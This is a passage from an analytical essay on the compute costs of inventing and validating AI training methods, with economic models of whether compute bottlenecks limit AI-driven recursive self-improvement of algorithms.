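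If we take 1991 as the origin, the idea needed almost no compute by comparison. A year on IBM's experimental GF11, at the speed it reached on backpropagation, would have supplied about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/700,000 of Barnett's figure. DeepSeek's paper added its own refinements, so his entry is a reasonable record of the compute used for that version, but a poor record of the compute needed to come up with the idea.

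A smaller change affects FlashAttention, a way to compute the transformer's comparisons between words without storing them all at once. Barnett dates it to May 2022, at 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. He separately lists a December 2021 paper by Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, which had already shown how to save the memory and took 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the method is defined only by its memory saving, the two entries merge, which moves the origin five months earlier and cuts the compute about 300-fold. They stay separate if the definition also requires the gain in speed on graphics processors.

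Two methods appear twice. Fill-in-the-middle trains a model to supply missing text from inside a passage, and multi-token prediction trains it to predict several words ahead. OpenAI researchers introduced fill-in-the-middle in 2022, and DeepSeek checked it again in 2024 with slightly more compute. If we merge each pair and date mixture of experts to 1991, the share of methods that took less than 10²¹ operations rises from 50 to 56 per cent (19 of 34).

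Barnett's main finding therefore still holds, but his growth rate is harder to interpret. Seven of his eight entries for 2024 took more than 6 × 10²² operations, and four of those seven come from DeepSeek, which was probably using the compute to confirm that designs worked in large models. Some of the growth he measured may therefore be in the compute used to recognise good methods rather than to discover them.

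### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, on a small transformer. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed for a given result by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7.

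That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they compared LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large training run in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain. The transformer's newer components showed no such trend.

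The other gain that depended on scale came from a change in how developers divide training compute between network size and amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger network and less for more text. In 2022 the DeepMind team that built Chinchilla found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so that a hundred times the compute would train a network ten times as large on ten times as much text. The two methods give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gain had reached a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

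Everything else, whether measured or taken from other studies, multiplied the gain by 2.6, to about 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

These totals depend on a long extrapolation from small networks. They also differ between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose abstract on the conference's website gives 6,930 instead of 3,360, about double the figure. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the progress in software. If so, a history of methods covers less than half of that progress.

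Sanderson and colleagues similarly divide methods into compute-independent advances, which give about the same gains at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which give little or nothing in small runs and a lot in large ones. From published results, they estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50 times and mixture of experts 7 to 11 times, and classed both as compute-dependent. They then trained language models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. In the table, a gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

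| Method | Expected type | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which shares stored values to save memory | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips most comparisons between words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales numbers inside the network | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of words | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |

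This is weak support for the classification. The two "dependent" methods became less harmful in the larger model but never helped, and the two "independent" ones lost part of their advantage. The scores are also inconsistent with the formula that Sanderson and colleagues give, under which a method that ends with a lower loss than the baseline after the same number of steps must score at least 1. In the larger model, both dependent methods ended with a lower loss (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542 for the baseline) but scored below 1.

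### Cheap to invent, expensive to recognise

The idea behind the classification can be shown without those scores. Suppose a new method equals the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its relative advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² operations it is 16 times better. At 10¹⁶ it is four times worse, so anyone who tests it only at that size will drop it. Writing the method down may have taken an afternoon, but directly showing even a twofold advantage takes a test of 10¹⁹ operations, a thousand times the size of the small one.

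In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson, who also co-wrote the paper by Sanderson and colleagues, considers it a key question whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The direct test, which takes much more compute, is unnecessary if the trend is visible in smaller runs. In the example, the new method would be 16, 8 and then 4 times worse in runs of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations. Those three runs together use about a thousandth of the compute of the direct test, and a careful researcher could extrapolate from them to predict that the new method will do better at larger scale.

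Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer began to outperform the LSTM in networks with fewer than 30 million weights, which suggests that small runs can reveal an advantage that holds at large scale. But they already knew which design had proved better, and they warn that methods whose gains depend on scale are hard to identify early.

Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from smaller runs and got the recipe wrong. According to Barnett's table, the Chinchilla paper that corrected them used 10²³ operations. Later researchers blamed the mistake partly on the small size of Kaplan's networks, partly on leaving some weights out of the count, and partly on a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The last two problems could have been found without a huge run, so some of the compute used to recognize the right recipe was needed only because of an error in method.

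### Many researchers and few experiments

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled what happens when AI joins in the research. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without any further increase in outside inputs if

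r × e × c > 1,

where r is the return to research effort, e is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and c is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms.

They estimated r at about 1 and c at 6.5, using an index of AI capabilities published by Epoch AI. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that they were four times as productive with its models, which had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect per point is rising.

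Experiment compute enters the model as a possible bottleneck. If AI researchers multiply and the number of experiments stays fixed, each additional researcher may add less, and e falls. Economists often describe such a case with the formula

output = (½ Kᵖ + ½ Lᵖ)^(1/p),

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and p measures how easily one replaces the other. If p is −0.2, K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the second term vanishes and output can't rise above (½)⁻⁵ = 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 times the present pace for that value. With p at −1 the ceiling is only 2, and with p above zero there is no ceiling.

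Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. It is above 1 when labour can readily replace compute and 0 when it can't replace it at all. Using raw research compute, they got 2.58. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

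The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are enough to recognise a good method. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the result, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort it.

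Cunningham and colleagues also ask why so much past progress depended on scale. As an extreme case, they imagine a world where capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. In such a world, AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would soon stop making progress.

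But they suggest another explanation: developers looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected larger runs. With fixed compute, nobody would have had a reason to look for such methods or a way to validate them, and researchers might have found better ways to use small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. So the prevalence of scale-dependent methods in the past doesn't settle what would happen if compute were limited. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise finds that such methods can support an argument for or against an acceleration.

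### Neglected ideas and the cost of testing them

On an optimistic reading, the old dates suggest that plentiful AI reasoning could recover neglected ideas and shorten lags. Werbos's thesis lay under papers on a desk, Zhang described his network in Japanese, and practitioners forgot the advice about the forget gate's bias. A system that could read every thesis in every language and try each method on problems from other fields might have avoided some of those delays. Karpathy's improvements to the 1989 network suggest how much know-how alone can help. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, and better predictions would mean fewer failed experiments.

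A pessimist would reply that we know which old ideas were good only because people later tested them. In 1991 a reader would have found Hochreiter's gates among many other proposals, most of which never proved useful.

Suppose there are 1,000 neglected ideas, five of them valuable, and each test takes 1 per cent of the compute used in the largest training run of the day. Testing them all takes as much compute as ten such runs. A researcher with good judgement who discards 900 ideas but keeps four of the valuable ones needs only one run's worth of compute, and this large reduction would shorten lags. But if the largest run then grows tenfold and the tests have to grow with it, the remaining 100 tests take as many operations as all 1,000 did before.

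Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from economic estimates. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, though nobody knows whether they do. Researchers may learn little about very large models from small experiments, but they can already make some predictions from very small runs, and more research could improve those predictions.

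Compute for tests may not be the only limit on AI agents that do research, either. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers continued to bring gains. Tests on a small model are fairly cheap, so the agents may have run short of good ideas. However, the agents' result comes from a single run, and newer systems may do better.

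AI companies could test this most directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment but note that it would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
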